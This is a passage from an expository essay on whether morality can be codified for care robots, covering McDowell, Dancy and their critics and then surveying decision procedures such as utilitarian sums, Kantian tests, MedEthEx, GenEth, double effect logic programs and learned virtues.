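His answer uses an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein. A pupil learning to add 2 correctly writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on up to 1000, but then continues with 1004, 1008 and sees nothing wrong. Nothing he wrote or said earlier ruled this out, not even "I'm adding 2 each time", because he may have understood those words differently. People nevertheless agree on how to continue the series. McDowell, following the philosopher Stanley Cavell, attributed this agreement to shared "forms of life", meaning common interests,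 feelings and responses, and a common sense of what is similar to what. If even arithmetic depends on this shared background, then moral judgment is not made less rational by depending on it more openly.

This answers the objection but does not establish the third premise. Arithmetic depends on the shared background, yet "add 2" is still a perfectly good rule, as McDowell accepted. Morality might have rules like that too. People often write a sensible moral rule and then meet a case it gets wrong, which is good evidence that morality has no such rules, but not proof.

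McDowell also thought that a virtuous person sees which concern matters in a situation, rather than deducing it. For example, someone who could go to a pleasant party learns that a friend is in trouble, and stays to comfort the friend because they see the trouble as the fact that matters. McDowell thought that no ranking of concerns drawn up in advance could replace this perception. A care robot would need something like it when a patient refuses a tablet while crying, since a rule about refusals would not take the crying into account.

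### Dancy and reasons that change sides

Jonathan Dancy is the best-known defender of moral particularism, the view that moral judgment does not depend on general principles. His main argument starts from holism about reasons. According to holism, a fact that is a reason for an act in one case may be no reason in another, or may be a reason against it.

*Applications in the Theory of Practical Reasons* (2013), a teaching handout by Selim Berker, discusses Dancy's example of a borrowed book. If Ann has borrowed a book from Ben, she normally has a reason to return it to him. But suppose Ben stole it from the library. Dancy holds that Ann then has no reason at all to return it to Ben, because the theft removes her reason rather than outweighing it. He calls the theft a disabler. An enabler is a fact that must hold for another fact to count as a reason. Other facts can strengthen or weaken a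 reason without removing it.

Reasons can also reverse. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. For someone who has knowingly taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, the same appearance is a reason to believe it is blue. Dancy thought that everyone accepts holism about reasons for belief, and that it would be incredible if moral reasons worked differently. Berker was less sure that everyone accepts it. Some philosophers would say that the red appearance still counts in favour of believing the thing is red, but that knowing about the drug counts more heavily against it.

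The same fact could easily give a medicine robot a reason to act in one case and a reason not to in another. When a man has missed a tablet and his daughter comes into the room, her arrival is a reason to mention it if he wants her to help with his treatment, but a reason to keep quiet if he has not told her that he is ill.

McDowell argues that a moral rule such as "Return what you borrow" may be sound as far as it goes, but its author will eventually meet a case it does not cover. Dancy argues that a fact that counts in favour of one act can count against another. If he is right, it may be a mistake even to program a robot to treat a certain fact as always counting in favour of an act. A philosopher can accept one claim and reject the other. Kindness might always count in an act's favour although nobody can list every kind act, and the changing importance of having borrowed a book might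 follow a short rule about who owns it. Chappell (2005), in *Ethics without Principles*, a review of Dancy's book of the same name, stressed that particularism must be more than the view that nobody should make moral decisions mechanically, which many of Dancy's opponents share.

### Replies in defence of principles

Ross proposed a list of prima facie duties, but he did not think it useful to look for exceptionless rules about what a person should do overall, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016). He did think that certain features of an act always count the same way, so that breaking a promise counts against an act even when the act is right.

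Dancy objected that a promise made under duress gives no reason to keep it. A follower of Ross can answer that the duty was always to keep promises freely made, just as Ann's duty was to return the book to its rightful owner. Once the condition is part of the duty, the reversals disappear. Dancy replied that such conditions will multiply until the duty describes nearly everything about the situation, which would make it useless in practice. Berker doubted this, because it is hard to think of more than three or four conditions for any of Dancy's examples. Dancy also argued that even if the list of conditions stops, nothing guarantees that it must, though a designer probably doesn't need that guarantee.

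Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge gave a more general defence in *Principled Ethics* (2006). They pointed out that holism is compatible with principles, because the ways in which reasons change may themselves follow a pattern. On their reading of Kant, for example, the fact that an act would make someone happy counts in its favour when the happiness is consistent with the moral law and counts for nothing otherwise. They also argued that practical wisdom, which lets some people judge well in a wide range of new situations, is possible only if a finite number of features can be reasons and a finite number of conditions can affect them in regular ways. Critics replied that people learn many things without principles, and that even a wise person's skill may fail in a completely new situation.

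Berker (2007) raised a different objection to particularism, arguing that it leaves its defenders with no coherent notion of a reason. Particularists deny that any finite rule determines which facts are reasons or how reasons combine into a verdict. But saying that a fact "counts in favour" of an act explains very little if nothing general connects what counts in favour with what one should do.

None of this supplies a rule for a robot, because a principle may exist without anyone being able to write it down, and people writing a code need principles they can use. The encyclopedia distinguishes standards, which explain why acts are right or wrong, from guides, which help people decide. In the stock market, "buy low and sell high" explains success but is hopeless as advice, while "have a diversified portfolio" is good advice. A code consists mostly of guides. Somebody who agreed with Dancy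 that there are no moral standards could therefore consistently accept such a code, although, according to the encyclopedia, nobody is known to have taken that position.

The American philosopher Bernard Gert came closer to what someone writing a code needs. He reduced common morality to ten rules, among them "do not kill", "do not deceive", "keep your promises" and "do your duty", and added a procedure for justifying exceptions. The person considering an exception first describes the act using only morally relevant facts, such as the harm it would cause or prevent, what the people affected want, and whether there is a better alternative. The person then compares what would happen if everyone knew that people may break the rule in such cases with what would happen if everyone knew that they may not. Gert considered an exception justified only if an impartial, rational person could favour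 allowing it publicly.

A carer might hide crushed tablets in the yoghurt of a competent resident who has refused them, breaking the rule against deceiving in order to prevent harm. But if everyone knew that carers were allowed to do this, residents would have good reason to distrust their food, and some might stop eating it, so the exception fails under Gert's procedure. The procedure also rules out any other exception that a robot's makers would be unwilling to announce. It is not mechanical, however, because somebody has to estimate the consequences, and Gert accepted that impartial people can disagree about them.

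Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, in their textbook *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, start from four principles: respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good, and justice. These are too abstract to settle a case, so people have to specify them by adding who must do what, when and to whom. "Respect autonomy" might become "follow the written wishes that a patient recorded while competent", and then "follow them unless the patient has since withdrawn them". When an unforeseen case arises, people can make the principle more specific. Beauchamp and Childress accept that some conflicts will remain and that people will then have to weigh the principles against each other. McDowell could reply that specifying the principles takes the same judgment that he said no code contains. That seems right, but a committee can exercise that judgment before the robot begins caring for patients.

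There is also a practical case for rules. Particularists worry that rules lead people to force a complicated situation into a familiar category, while generalists worry that people without rules make exceptions in their own favour. A robot has no interests to favour, but its manufacturer does, and it is harder to make unnoticed exceptions to a published rule. According to the encyclopedia, much of the research in other fields suggests that rules do better than expert judgment. Some of that research concerns clinical prediction, where predictions can eventually be checked against what happened, but moral decisions can seldom be checked this way.

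### The closed bedroom

Suppose the code for a care robot contains the clause "Do not enter a closed bedroom without permission." The clause is good because care home residents have little privacy apart from that door. The designers then consider exceptions.

The robot hears a thud, knocks, and gets no answer. Most people would want it to go in, so the designers add an exception for a suspected fall. But the next thud is a dropped book. The resident has taken out her hearing aids and doesn't hear the knock, so the robot enters while she is undressing. The designers could require a second sign, such as a groan, before the robot enters, but this would delay help for someone who had fallen and was unconscious.

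Even fire, which looks like the easiest exception, can be a reason for or against opening the door, as Dancy would expect. If the fire is in the bedroom, the robot should go in or at least open the door, but if it is in the corridor, opening the door may let in smoke.

A resident with delirium, a sudden confusion that often accompanies illness and may come and go, shouts at the robot to stay out. She may not be competent to refuse, so the designers allow the robot to enter. But a machine coming through the door in the dark could terrify a confused person. Her delirium makes her refusal count for less, but it is also a reason for the robot to wait outside and call a nurse.

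Earlier instructions create further difficulties because circumstances change. One resident tells the robot on Monday to come in every morning without knocking, but by Thursday her sister is sleeping in the room. Another tells it never to come in, whatever happens, and then falls.

The list will probably grow more slowly as the designers deal with the common cases, and Berker's observation that three or four conditions usually exhaust an example gives some hope that it will stay short. But even a list that has stopped growing can leave disputes because, as McDowell noted, any general formula in such matters will contain terms that have hard cases of their own. "Suspected fall", "confused" and "permission" are such terms. Designers could replace the whole list with its purpose, and let the robot enter only when somebody inside is probably in serious danger and no person can get there in time.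 This covers cases that nobody has thought of, but it requires the robot to judge what serious danger is, which the list was meant to avoid.

A default helps more. When the list does not cover a case, the robot stays outside, keeps knocking and calls the person on duty. It then always has an instruction, though sometimes a bad one. The list can therefore converge on usable instructions for this robot, though there is little reason to think it would ever converge on what a good nurse would do at every door.

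### The argument applied to machines

In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued against autonomous weapons on the grounds that moral judgment cannot be codified. As the legal scholar John Danaher summarized their reasoning on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions, a weapon could exercise moral judgment only if such judgment could be codified, so a weapon cannot exercise it. They cited McDowell and Dancy, among others, against codifiability. They spent much less time on the claim that a machine's judgment would have to be codified, which seemed obvious to them because programmers give computers step-by-step instructions.

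Danaher thought that claim was hasty, since the instructions may specify how the machine should learn from sample cases and need not mention morality at all. He also asked why moral judgment should matter so much if the machine behaves better without it. In his example, it is hard to prefer a soldier with sound judgment who picks the wrong target 20 per cent of the time over a weapon with no moral judgment that does so 5 per cent of the time.

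Purves, Jenkins and Strawser answered that people who fight in a just war must act for the right reasons, and that a machine cannot do this even when it does the right thing. They compared an autonomous weapon to a sociopathic soldier who obeys the rules but cannot appreciate the moral reasons behind them. They considered this a strong objection, but one that sufficiently better performance could outweigh. However, Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, argued that machines could in principle respond to moral reasons without being conscious.

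The objection is weaker for a care robot. A patient might well mind if a nurse accepted his refusal only because it saved her work. But he mainly needs a robot to accept the refusal, and he can ask about its designers' reasons.

Graff (2024), in the journal *Ethics and Information Technology*, applied the argument to just such a robot. Graff's central idea is moral sensitivity, the practical skill of recognising which features of a situation matter morally and how. In the example, an elderly patient refuses a medicine, and the robot must decide whether to alert his family. A designer might write a rule to alert them whenever missing the medicine raises the risk of a lethal disease. But the right decision also depends on the patient's competence and on whether his family is overbearing, and families can be overbearing in countless ways. If the designer adds that the family must be "appropriately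 concerned", the robot needs more rules for recognising appropriate concern from visits, remarks and tones of voice.

People miss such things too, as Graff acknowledged, but others can correct them by pointing out what they overlooked, and they may then notice similar things elsewhere. Adding a rule to a robot fixes one fault without making the robot more sensitive in general.

Graff allowed that moral machines may be feasible in domains where designers can list nearly all the features that could matter and state without exceptions how each one matters. Graff proposed two rough signs of such a domain. The first is that it belongs to public morality, where an agent acts for an organisation and should not give weight to personal relationships. The second is that people do not want officials to use individual discretion in it. Disaster triage, the sorting of patients when there are too few resources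 to treat everyone at once, is a plausible case, and most countries already use checklists or decision trees for it. The Dutch childcare benefit scandal is a warning against removing too much discretion. Between 2004 and 2019 the tax office falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, mostly over innocent administrative errors, and some critics put part of the blame on checklists and algorithms that left officials too little freedom to look at individual cases.

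By these tests, a robot should not decide whether to tell a patient's family about a refusal. But the tests work better on individual rules than on whole jobs. The same robot can safely follow a rule against giving one patient another's tablets, which applies regardless of family circumstances.

### Whether a narrow job escapes the argument

McDowell argued that a whole moral outlook cannot be codified. His argument does not rule out a useful code for a robot that delivers medicine, just as Aristotle's does not rule out passing laws. A partial code can be correct about what it covers and require the robot to call a person about the rest.

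Even a robot with a narrow job can face a wide range of moral considerations. McDowell saw no limit to the kinds that can arise together in one situation. On a medicine round, a robot whose only job is to deliver tablets may find a resident crying, a visitor going through a handbag, or bruises on somebody's arm. A partial code is safest under the conditions that suit operational morality, which are closed surroundings and few options. A locked pharmacy meets both conditions. A robot that goes into bedrooms may have few options, but its surroundings are not closed.

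Prohibitions also work better as rules than positive instructions do. "Never force a tablet into a patient's mouth" has few plausible exceptions, and the robot can always obey it by doing nothing, whereas "See that the patient is well cared for" can require almost anything. But doing nothing can also hurt people, as when a resident is lying on the floor behind a closed door.

Uncodifiability is also less of a problem for a code written for designers than for rules written for a machine. McDowell thought that people can teach a moral outlook with approximate generalisations and examples, as long as the listener catches on to what "and so on" means. Designers can catch on in this way. If they read "respect the resident's privacy" with three examples, they can understand that it also covers a half-open bathroom door. They face the problem again when they have to build a robot that understands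 this too.

### Learning from examples

Bottom-up learning seems to avoid the problem of writing morality down as rules, since it needs no stated rule. Dancy suggested that neural networks might help with moral learning, and his particularism inspired Guarini's early experiment, which drew on the moral intuitions of 60 college students.

Graff's objection draws on the example of the pupil who writes 1004 after 1000. Any finite set of examples can be continued in endlessly many ways. Human learners mostly continue in the same way because they share a biology and an upbringing. A child follows a pointing finger, hears disapproval in a voice, and can answer the question "How would you feel?" A network, on Graff's account, receives only a label such as "wrong". Tiny changes to a picture that make no real difference to a human eye can lead an image classifier to label a panda a gibbon. Graff imagined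 a care robot that learns to step in when a forgetful patient on a gluten-free diet orders bread. If the robot has learned to react to the shape of the food, it will still step in when the shop starts selling gluten-free loaves.

This account of training is out of date. A language model does not share human biology or grow up in a family, but it learns from an enormous amount of writing by people who do, including their explanations of why things are wrong. A robot that runs on one can know what gluten-free bread is, and its owner can correct it in ordinary words.

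It also undermines the claim that a machine's moral judgment must be codified. A trained network is a finite program and could be called a code, but nobody can read a principle in it. Philosophers on both sides of the particularism debate agree that a list giving a verdict for every possible situation would not be a moral principle, because it would explain nothing. A network that judged well would therefore not be a counterexample to McDowell, just as a wise nurse is not.

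Graff's point about evidence is stronger. Graff accepted that a learning machine might do the right thing as often as a good person, but asked how anyone could know this in advance. When a nurse says "I see, I should have asked him first", her colleagues have some reason to expect her to do better, because they know what people like themselves usually think and do when they say such things. A language model learned the words from text and may produce them whether or not it will act differently next time. Tests on new cases help, but a robot may still act wrongly in the next case after passing a thousand of them.

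Graff thought that, outside restricted domains, a hybrid of rules and learning would have the faults of both. If the rules always override the learned patterns, the machine will be too rigid, and if the learned patterns can override the rules, nobody can be sure what it will do. This is a fair objection to a hybrid meant to have full moral competence. It is a weaker objection to a robot that uses learned judgment to recognise a refusal and has a fixed rule against using force, because the rule limits the harm when the robot mistakes a refusal for consent.

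## How moral theories become decision procedures

A moral theory explains what makes acts right, but a robot needs a definite procedure that calculates an action from stated inputs. Researchers have written or proposed such procedures for most of the well-known theories. They can be compared using one small case, in which a patient has refused his evening heart tablet and the robot can wait, remind him again or notify a nurse.

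### Utilitarianism as arithmetic

Bentham already described utilitarianism as a kind of arithmetic. In its usual modern form, the right action is the one with the highest expected utility:

EU(a) = Σₒ P(o | a) × Σᵢ uᵢ(o)

Here *a* is an action, *o* is an outcome, P(o | a) is the probability of that outcome if the robot does *a*, and uᵢ(o) is the outcome's utility for person *i*, meaning how good or bad it is for them. For each outcome, the robot adds up the utilities of everyone affected and multiplies the sum by the outcome's probability. It then adds the results for all the outcomes.

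Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) described a simple program of this type, called JEREMY, in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*. For each action, the user lists the people it would affect, rates how pleasant or unpleasant the effect would be for each of them, from 2 down to −2, and estimates how likely that effect is. The program converts the likelihood to 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2, multiplies it by the rating for each person, and adds up the results. The researchers thought a machine could follow the theory at least as well as a person with the same data, because it would do the sums strictly and favour nobody.

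JEREMY's scales are enough to work through the heart tablet example with invented figures. Taking the tablet is worth 1 to the patient, and missing it is worth −2. The chance that he takes it is 0.2 if the robot waits, 0.5 if it reminds him and 0.8 if it notifies the nurse. A reminder annoys him, which counts as −1. A visit from the nurse annoys him just as much and also interrupts the nurse's work, which counts as another −1.

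| Action | Expected value from the tablet | Patient's annoyance | Nurse's interruption | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−2) = −1.4 | 0 | 0 | −1.4 |
| Remind | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.5 | −1 | 0 | −1.5 |
| Notify | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−2) = 0.4 | −1 | −1 | −1.6 |

The robot waits, but if the nurse doesn't mind the interruption, notifying scores −0.6 and easily becomes the best option. Whether the robot accepts the patient's refusal then depends on how the nurse feels about being called. The sum includes his right to refuse only as annoyance.

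A designer could add a penalty for going against a refusal. Fisher, List and colleagues report in *Engineering Moral Machines* that researchers at a 2016 seminar discussed whether every moral theory can be rewritten this way, as a ranking of consequences. They concluded that this approach has limits. If breaking a rule can itself count as a bad consequence, the ranking can reproduce almost any theory, but it is then of little use for encoding that theory in a machine.

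Adding utilities across people also causes problems. In an example from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, Jones is trapped under equipment in a television station and is getting painful electric shocks. Rescuing him means interrupting a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. If the robot simply adds utilities, the disappointment of enough viewers would outweigh his pain. Similarly, if notifying the nurse delays supper for the other residents, enough residents would justify leaving the patient alone, however ill he might become.

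The table also covers only one decision. A robot that chooses among 10 possible actions every quarter of an hour makes 20 choices in five hours, which gives 10²⁰ possible sequences of actions. A computer that checked a billion sequences a second would take about 3,000 years to check them all, even ignoring the different ways the patient might respond at each step. Programmers avoid such searches by looking only a few steps ahead or discarding unpromising sequences early. But *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) points out that someone then has to verify that the shortened calculation still gives correct answers. These difficulties are part of why Wallach and Allen judged top-down theory unworkable in real time.

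A machine can also shorten the search by stopping at an option that is good enough. *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* argues that a properly programmed machine may eventually have just one duty, to "satisfice" expected welfare, which means reaching an acceptable level rather than the maximum. Somebody has to set that level. In the example, a threshold of −1.5 would allow the robot either to wait or to remind the patient, and a threshold of −1 would rule out all three actions.

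### Kant's test as a consistency check

Kant's test evaluates a maxim and requires no utilities. A maxim is a statement of what the agent will do, in what circumstances and for what purpose. The test is to suppose that everyone acts on the maxim and check whether a contradiction results. In 2006 the philosopher Thomas Powers assessed whether a machine could use formal logic to apply this test and classify acts as forbidden, permissible or obligatory.

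Suppose the robot is considering the maxim "When a patient refuses a tablet, say that a relative has paid for it, so that he takes it." If every carer did this, patients would soon stop believing the lie, and it would no longer work. The maxim defeats its own purpose, so the robot must not act on it. Even this short argument depends on facts about how patients learn and talk to each other. Powers therefore thought that a Kantian machine would need a theory of common sense that lets it withdraw conclusions when it learns more.

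The result also depends heavily on the wording of the maxim. The robot could describe the same lie as "When a patient who remembers nothing from one day to the next refuses a heart tablet, say that a relative has paid for it." So few patients fit the description, and they forget so quickly, that the lie would still work even if every carer told it. The test can also reject harmless maxims. "Ring the night doctor at exactly nine, because the line is free then" fails, since the line would not be free if everyone rang at nine. A designer therefore needs a rule for which details belong in a maxim, and that rule is hard to write without already knowing which details matter morally.

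Powers also considered having the machine build up a set of maxims, checking each new one against those it has already accepted. The order in which it considers them can then matter. "Tell the nurse about every refusal" conflicts with "Keep a refusal private if the patient asks", so a robot will accept whichever it considers first and reject the other. Powers recognised that the machine would need rules of priority for adding maxims.

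The test offers little help with the original problem. Waiting, reminding the patient once and notifying the nurse all seem to pass when worded sensibly, so the robot may do any of them and still has to choose between them.

Computers are now very good at the logical part of such checks. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes how a language model extracted moral conflicts from four classic books and wrote each one in formal logic as a situation and two duties. A program called a solver then checked whether a person in the situation could fulfil either duty but not both. Of 185 conflicts, 156 passed. A robot's duties to report every refusal and to keep a particular refusal private would also pass. The solver can prove that the robot cannot do both, but the proof does not show which duty is more important.

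### Scoring duties in MedEthEx

Ross left people to settle conflicts between duties by intuition, and the Andersons feared that this would let people rationalise whatever they felt like doing. They proposed collecting cases on which ethicists agree and having a computer find a principle that fits them. They would then test the principle on further cases and revise it where it failed, a procedure adapted from the philosopher John Rawls.

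Anderson and colleagues described their first full system, MedEthEx, in 2006. It advises health workers when a competent adult has refused a recommended treatment and the worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. Its advice is based on three duties from Beauchamp and Childress: to prevent harm, to do good and to respect autonomy.

Each action gets a score for each duty. The score for harm runs from −2, if the action will probably lead to severe preventable harm, to +2, if it will probably prevent severe harm. The score for doing good uses the same range and measures changes in the patient's quality of life. For autonomy, trying again always scores −1, while accepting the refusal scores +2 if the health worker believes the decision is fully autonomous and +1 otherwise. A decision is fully autonomous if the patient makes it with enough understanding, without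 undue outside pressure, and without too much influence from pain, medication or irrational fear.

These scores allow 18 different cases, and MedEthEx learned from only four of them. The judgments came from Buchanan and Brock's work and from the project's own ethicist. Each number in the table is the better action's score minus the worse action's score.

| What the patient refuses, and why | Better action | Harm | Good | Autonomy |
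|---|---|---|---|---|
| A life-saving antibiotic, because of long-held religious beliefs | Accept | −4 | −4 | +3 |
| A drug that would only ease symptoms, because of a false rumour | Accept | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| Chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he wrongly believes he has no cancer | Try again | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| Simple surgery for a growth on his face, probably because of depression | Try again | 0 | +4 | −2 |

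The learning method was inductive logic programming, in which a computer searches for logical rules that cover all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. The negative examples here were the same four cases with the actions swapped. According to *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (2020), the Andersons used this method in all three of their systems to learn when one action "supersedes" another. In MedEthEx, the first action supersedes the second if the differences meet any one of these conditions:

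- autonomy is at least 3;
- harm is at least −1, good at least −3 and autonomy at least −1;
- harm is at least 1 and autonomy at least −2;
- good is at least 3 and autonomy at least −2.

Under the principle, the health worker should try again if the refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow some harm or deprive the patient of a great deal of good. The principle gave the right answer in the other 14 cases. This is a neat result, but the test was modest because the right answers came from the same people whose judgments the program had learned.

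For the heart tablet, the decision depends almost entirely on the autonomy score. If the patient understands what the tablet is for and doesn't want it, the health worker should accept his refusal even if he may die. If he refuses because he thinks his heart has healed, and missing the tablet would do him some harm, the health worker should try again. MedEthEx asks questions to help, but the user has to find out which of these is true.

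The Andersons said they had proved that giving each duty a fixed weight and adding up the scores cannot work, although it would be simpler. Two of the training cases show why, because no positive weights can satisfy both. In the chemotherapy case, the combined weights on harm and good must be greater than the weight on autonomy. In the antibiotic case, three times the weight on autonomy must be greater than four times the combined weights on harm and good.

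However, this depends on the scale, so whoever chose its numbers had already made part of the moral decision. If accepting a fully autonomous refusal scored +6 instead of +2, weights of 11 for harm, 6 for good and 10 for autonomy would give the right answer in all 18 cases.

### From an adviser to a medicine robot

MedEthEx only advises people. EthEl, the Andersons' eldercare system, itself acts on the principle, with "notify the overseer" in place of "try again". Its scores come from the doctor's estimates of harm and benefit and change as the hours pass. Suppose the doctor enters the maximum harm as 2 and says it would take eight hours to occur, and the harm builds up evenly. The score for notifying then rises by 0.25 an hour, and the score for not notifying falls by the same amount. After two hours the difference in harm reaches 1, and the robot should notify the overseer under the principle,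 unless it treats the refusal as fully autonomous.

Anderson and Anderson, in *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, imagined how a more capable EthEl might behave. A resident is busy talking and says he will take his medicine later. The medicine would only make him more comfortable, so the robot accepts the delay. When it reminds him again, he ignores it, though he will soon be in considerable pain without the medicine. The robot explains this to him and, when he still doesn't agree, fetches a nurse. It uses the same principle to rank everything else it might do, including charging its battery and fetching a book. The Andersons thought this better than a list of forbidden acts, because ethical behaviour also includes helping people.

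GenEth, the third system, does not start with a fixed list of duties. An ethicist describes a case, names the features that matter and says which action is better. The program starts with a principle that treats all actions as equally good. It then raises the minimum score required for each duty until the principle excludes every wrong answer. If this also excludes a right answer, the program adds another clause to cover it.

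GenEth can also detect contradictions. Suppose an ethicist enters two patients with identical scores but wants the robot to notify the nurse about only one of them. The ethicist then has to withdraw one of the judgments, use a finer scale or name a feature that distinguishes the patients, such as one having already discussed stopping the tablets with a doctor. This is useful for anyone drafting a code, even if no robot ever runs the resulting principle, because they have to explain why they treat two cases differently.

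For medicine reminders, GenEth produced a principle with three clauses. The robot should notify the overseer if any one of them holds:

- notifying is at least 1 point better at preventing harm;
- notifying is at least 3 points better for the patient's benefit;
- notifying is at most 1 point worse for harm, 3 points worse for benefit and 1 point worse for autonomy.

In Anderson and Anderson's worked example, notifying the doctor scores +1 for harm and −1 for autonomy, and not notifying scores the reverse. The difference in harm is 2, so the first clause, which does not mention autonomy, applies and the robot notifies the doctor. The robot would therefore report a patient who refuses an antibiotic on religious grounds, even though MedEthEx would treat his decision as final. This may be defensible, since telling a doctor is a smaller intrusion than pressing the patient again. But the reminder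 principle has no separate score for a fully autonomous refusal, so the robot cannot treat this patient differently from one who is confused.

A robot with such a principle can at least explain its choices. According to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), GenEth can state how two options compared on each feature and cite the principle used to choose between them. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) later used the same approach in a simulated and a real eldercare robot.

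### How far ethicists agreed with the principles

In *GenEth*, Anderson and Anderson (2014) tested the learned principles against the judgments of five ethicists. They called this an Ethical Turing Test, after Alan Turing's proposal for judging whether a machine is intelligent. The ethicists answered 28 multiple-choice questions on medicine reminders, refused treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Of their 140 answers, 123 (about 88 per cent) agreed with the system's.

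This figure makes GenEth look somewhat better than it should. About 60 per cent of the questions came from cases that GenEth had learned from. One of the five ethicists belonged to the project and agreed with the system every time. The other four agreed on 95 of 112 answers, or about 85 per cent, and the one who agreed least did so on 75 per cent. Guessing would also have produced a fair amount of agreement, because GenEth's dilemmas have only two possible actions. Still, on every question, a majority of the ethicists agreed with the system.

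Disagreement was most common on whether a health worker should try again after a patient refuses treatment. The Andersons took some comfort from this, because they thought that question too sensitive for a machine to handle alone. They considered medicine reminders less sensitive, but a robot that reminds a patient who has already refused is also trying again, perhaps several times a day.

The Andersons favoured Ross because his theory allows exceptions that stricter theories do not. Critics replied that this assumes, without proving, that those exceptions are right. A utilitarian can make the same objection to the Andersons' method, since ethicists who share Ross's intuitions will naturally approve of a principle drawn from those intuitions.

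Others have since worked with the same duties. *Building an Algorithmic Advisory System for Moral Decision Making* describes an adviser that represents a medical case as a network of facts joined by causal links and uses machine learning to model how people would decide.

### Double effect in a logic program

The doctrine of double effect permits someone to cause harm as a foreseen side effect of doing enough good, but not as the means to that good. In the trolley cases, turning the trolley onto a side track kills one person as a side effect, whereas pushing a man in front of the trolley uses his death to stop it.

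Pereira and Saptawijaya wrote this doctrine as a logic program. Its inputs are the possible actions and rules for what each would cause. The program works out the effects of each action and discards any action that uses harm to a person as the means to the goal, even if it would do the least harm overall. It then prefers whichever remaining action does the least harm.

This gives a sensible distinction in the case of the patient who has refused his heart tablet. Notifying the nurse may upset him, but the program can permit it because his distress plays no part in getting him the tablet. Telling him falsely that he will die tonight may upset him no more, but the fear is meant to make him swallow the tablet. The program would reject the lie without comparing the amounts of distress.

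A program can tell a means from a side effect only if the programmer has described the causes correctly. Suppose the robot gives a patient an accurate but frightening account of heart failure. If the programmer wrote that the information changes the patient's mind and fear is a by-product, the program permits the account. If the programmer wrote that fear changes his mind, the program forbids it. Probably both descriptions are partly true. In a review of Pereira and Saptawijaya's later book, *Programming Machine Ethics*, Welsh (2016) praised it for going deeper than any other book on the subject, but noted that it is mostly about programming normative rules rather than deciding on them.

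### Virtue as a learned disposition

Virtue ethics is harder to turn into a procedure because it evaluates the agent's character rather than individual acts. Tolmeijer and colleagues surveyed the field and found no system that used virtue ethics alone. They doubted that anyone could tell whether a machine is virtuous by watching what it does, since its reasons matter too.

In his doctoral thesis, *How to build nice robots* (2025), the Swedish philosopher Jakob Stenseke develops a computational version of virtue ethics. He treats a virtue as a disposition, a learned tendency to respond to a type of situation in a certain way. The machine acts on its dispositions, measures the result against a goal its designers set, and adjusts the dispositions accordingly. The goal takes the place of Aristotle's *eudaimonia*, or flourishing. Stenseke tried the idea in a simulation of the tragedy of the commons,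 in which everyone suffers if each agent takes too much of a shared resource.

A medicine robot's patience could be a number that determines how long it waits before reminding someone again. The number goes up when a resident snaps at the robot for asking too soon, and down when a resident forgets the tablet altogether. After some weeks the robot might time its reminders quite well, without comparing sequences of actions or consulting a list of duties.

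But someone has to define flourishing in terms the robot can measure. Tablets taken and smiles received are both easy to count, but they would give the robot very different characters. The robot would also have trouble explaining why it waited forty minutes rather than twenty, except by pointing to its past experience. Stenseke argues that designers should work from the bottom up and pay close attention to the human practice the machine will join. In a care home, they might start by watching how experienced nurses deal with refusals.

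### Reasons, default rules and priorities

*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) proposes combining learning with explicit reasons. In reinforcement learning, a machine tries different actions and learns to repeat the ones that earn rewards. Trying to make such a machine moral by rewarding good outcomes and penalising bad ones brings back utilitarian arithmetic, since a large enough reward for finishing the job can outweigh a moral penalty. Dargasz instead gave the machine a separate module for moral reasons.

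Her example is a robot that has to deliver a parcel across a narrow bridge. People stand on the bridge, and some fall into dangerous water. The module contains default rules, an idea she took from the philosopher John Horty. A default rule links a fact to an obligation that normally follows from it but can give way to another:

- if someone is in the water, rescue them;
- if someone is on the bridge, do not push them off.

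When both facts hold and the robot cannot meet both obligations, it follows the higher-priority rule. Marek Sergot had earlier proposed similar ranked rules and written them as a logic program, according to *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*.

The robot does not need all its rules at the start. If it ignores a drowning person and continues its delivery, a "moral judge", such as a group of the people its work affects, tells it that it had a reason to attempt a rescue. The robot then adds the missing rule. It can learn priorities from corrections in the same way. Other parts of the program ensure that the robot follows the rules. For example, a filter can block movements that might knock somebody off the bridge, while a separately trained network carries out rescues.

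A medicine robot might start with the rule "If a competent patient refuses, accept it and tell nobody." After it accepts a patient's refusal of a heart tablet, the nurse tells it that the risk of serious harm was a reason to notify her. The robot adds a second rule, "If there is a risk of serious harm, notify the nurse." The next time both rules apply, the nurse has to tell it which has priority. Another nurse can read this correction, unlike a change to a reward.

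Dargasz built a prototype that learned its obligations from feedback in simulated bridge worlds and acted on them, but she acknowledged that the approach neglects consequences and their probabilities. For example, if a rule about serious harm has priority, a robot notifies a nurse whether the risk is 1 per cent or 60 per cent, unless somebody divides "risk of serious harm" into several facts with a rule for each.

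The quality of the priorities also depends on the judge. Dargasz wrote that a robot is arguably reasoning soundly if it ranks rescue first and therefore pushes one person off the bridge to save another from drowning. Many defenders of double effect would disagree. The default rules do not settle that dispute, and the robot will follow whichever ranking its judge teaches it.

### How many of the systems were tested

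Tolmeijer and colleagues examined 49 papers describing 48 ethical machines. More than half of the papers contained no evaluation or only an informal one, such as a few example scenarios. About half of the rest reported tests, and the other half offered formal proofs. So somewhat less than a quarter of the papers compared a machine's answers with an outside standard, which could be the law or the judgment of ordinary people or experts.

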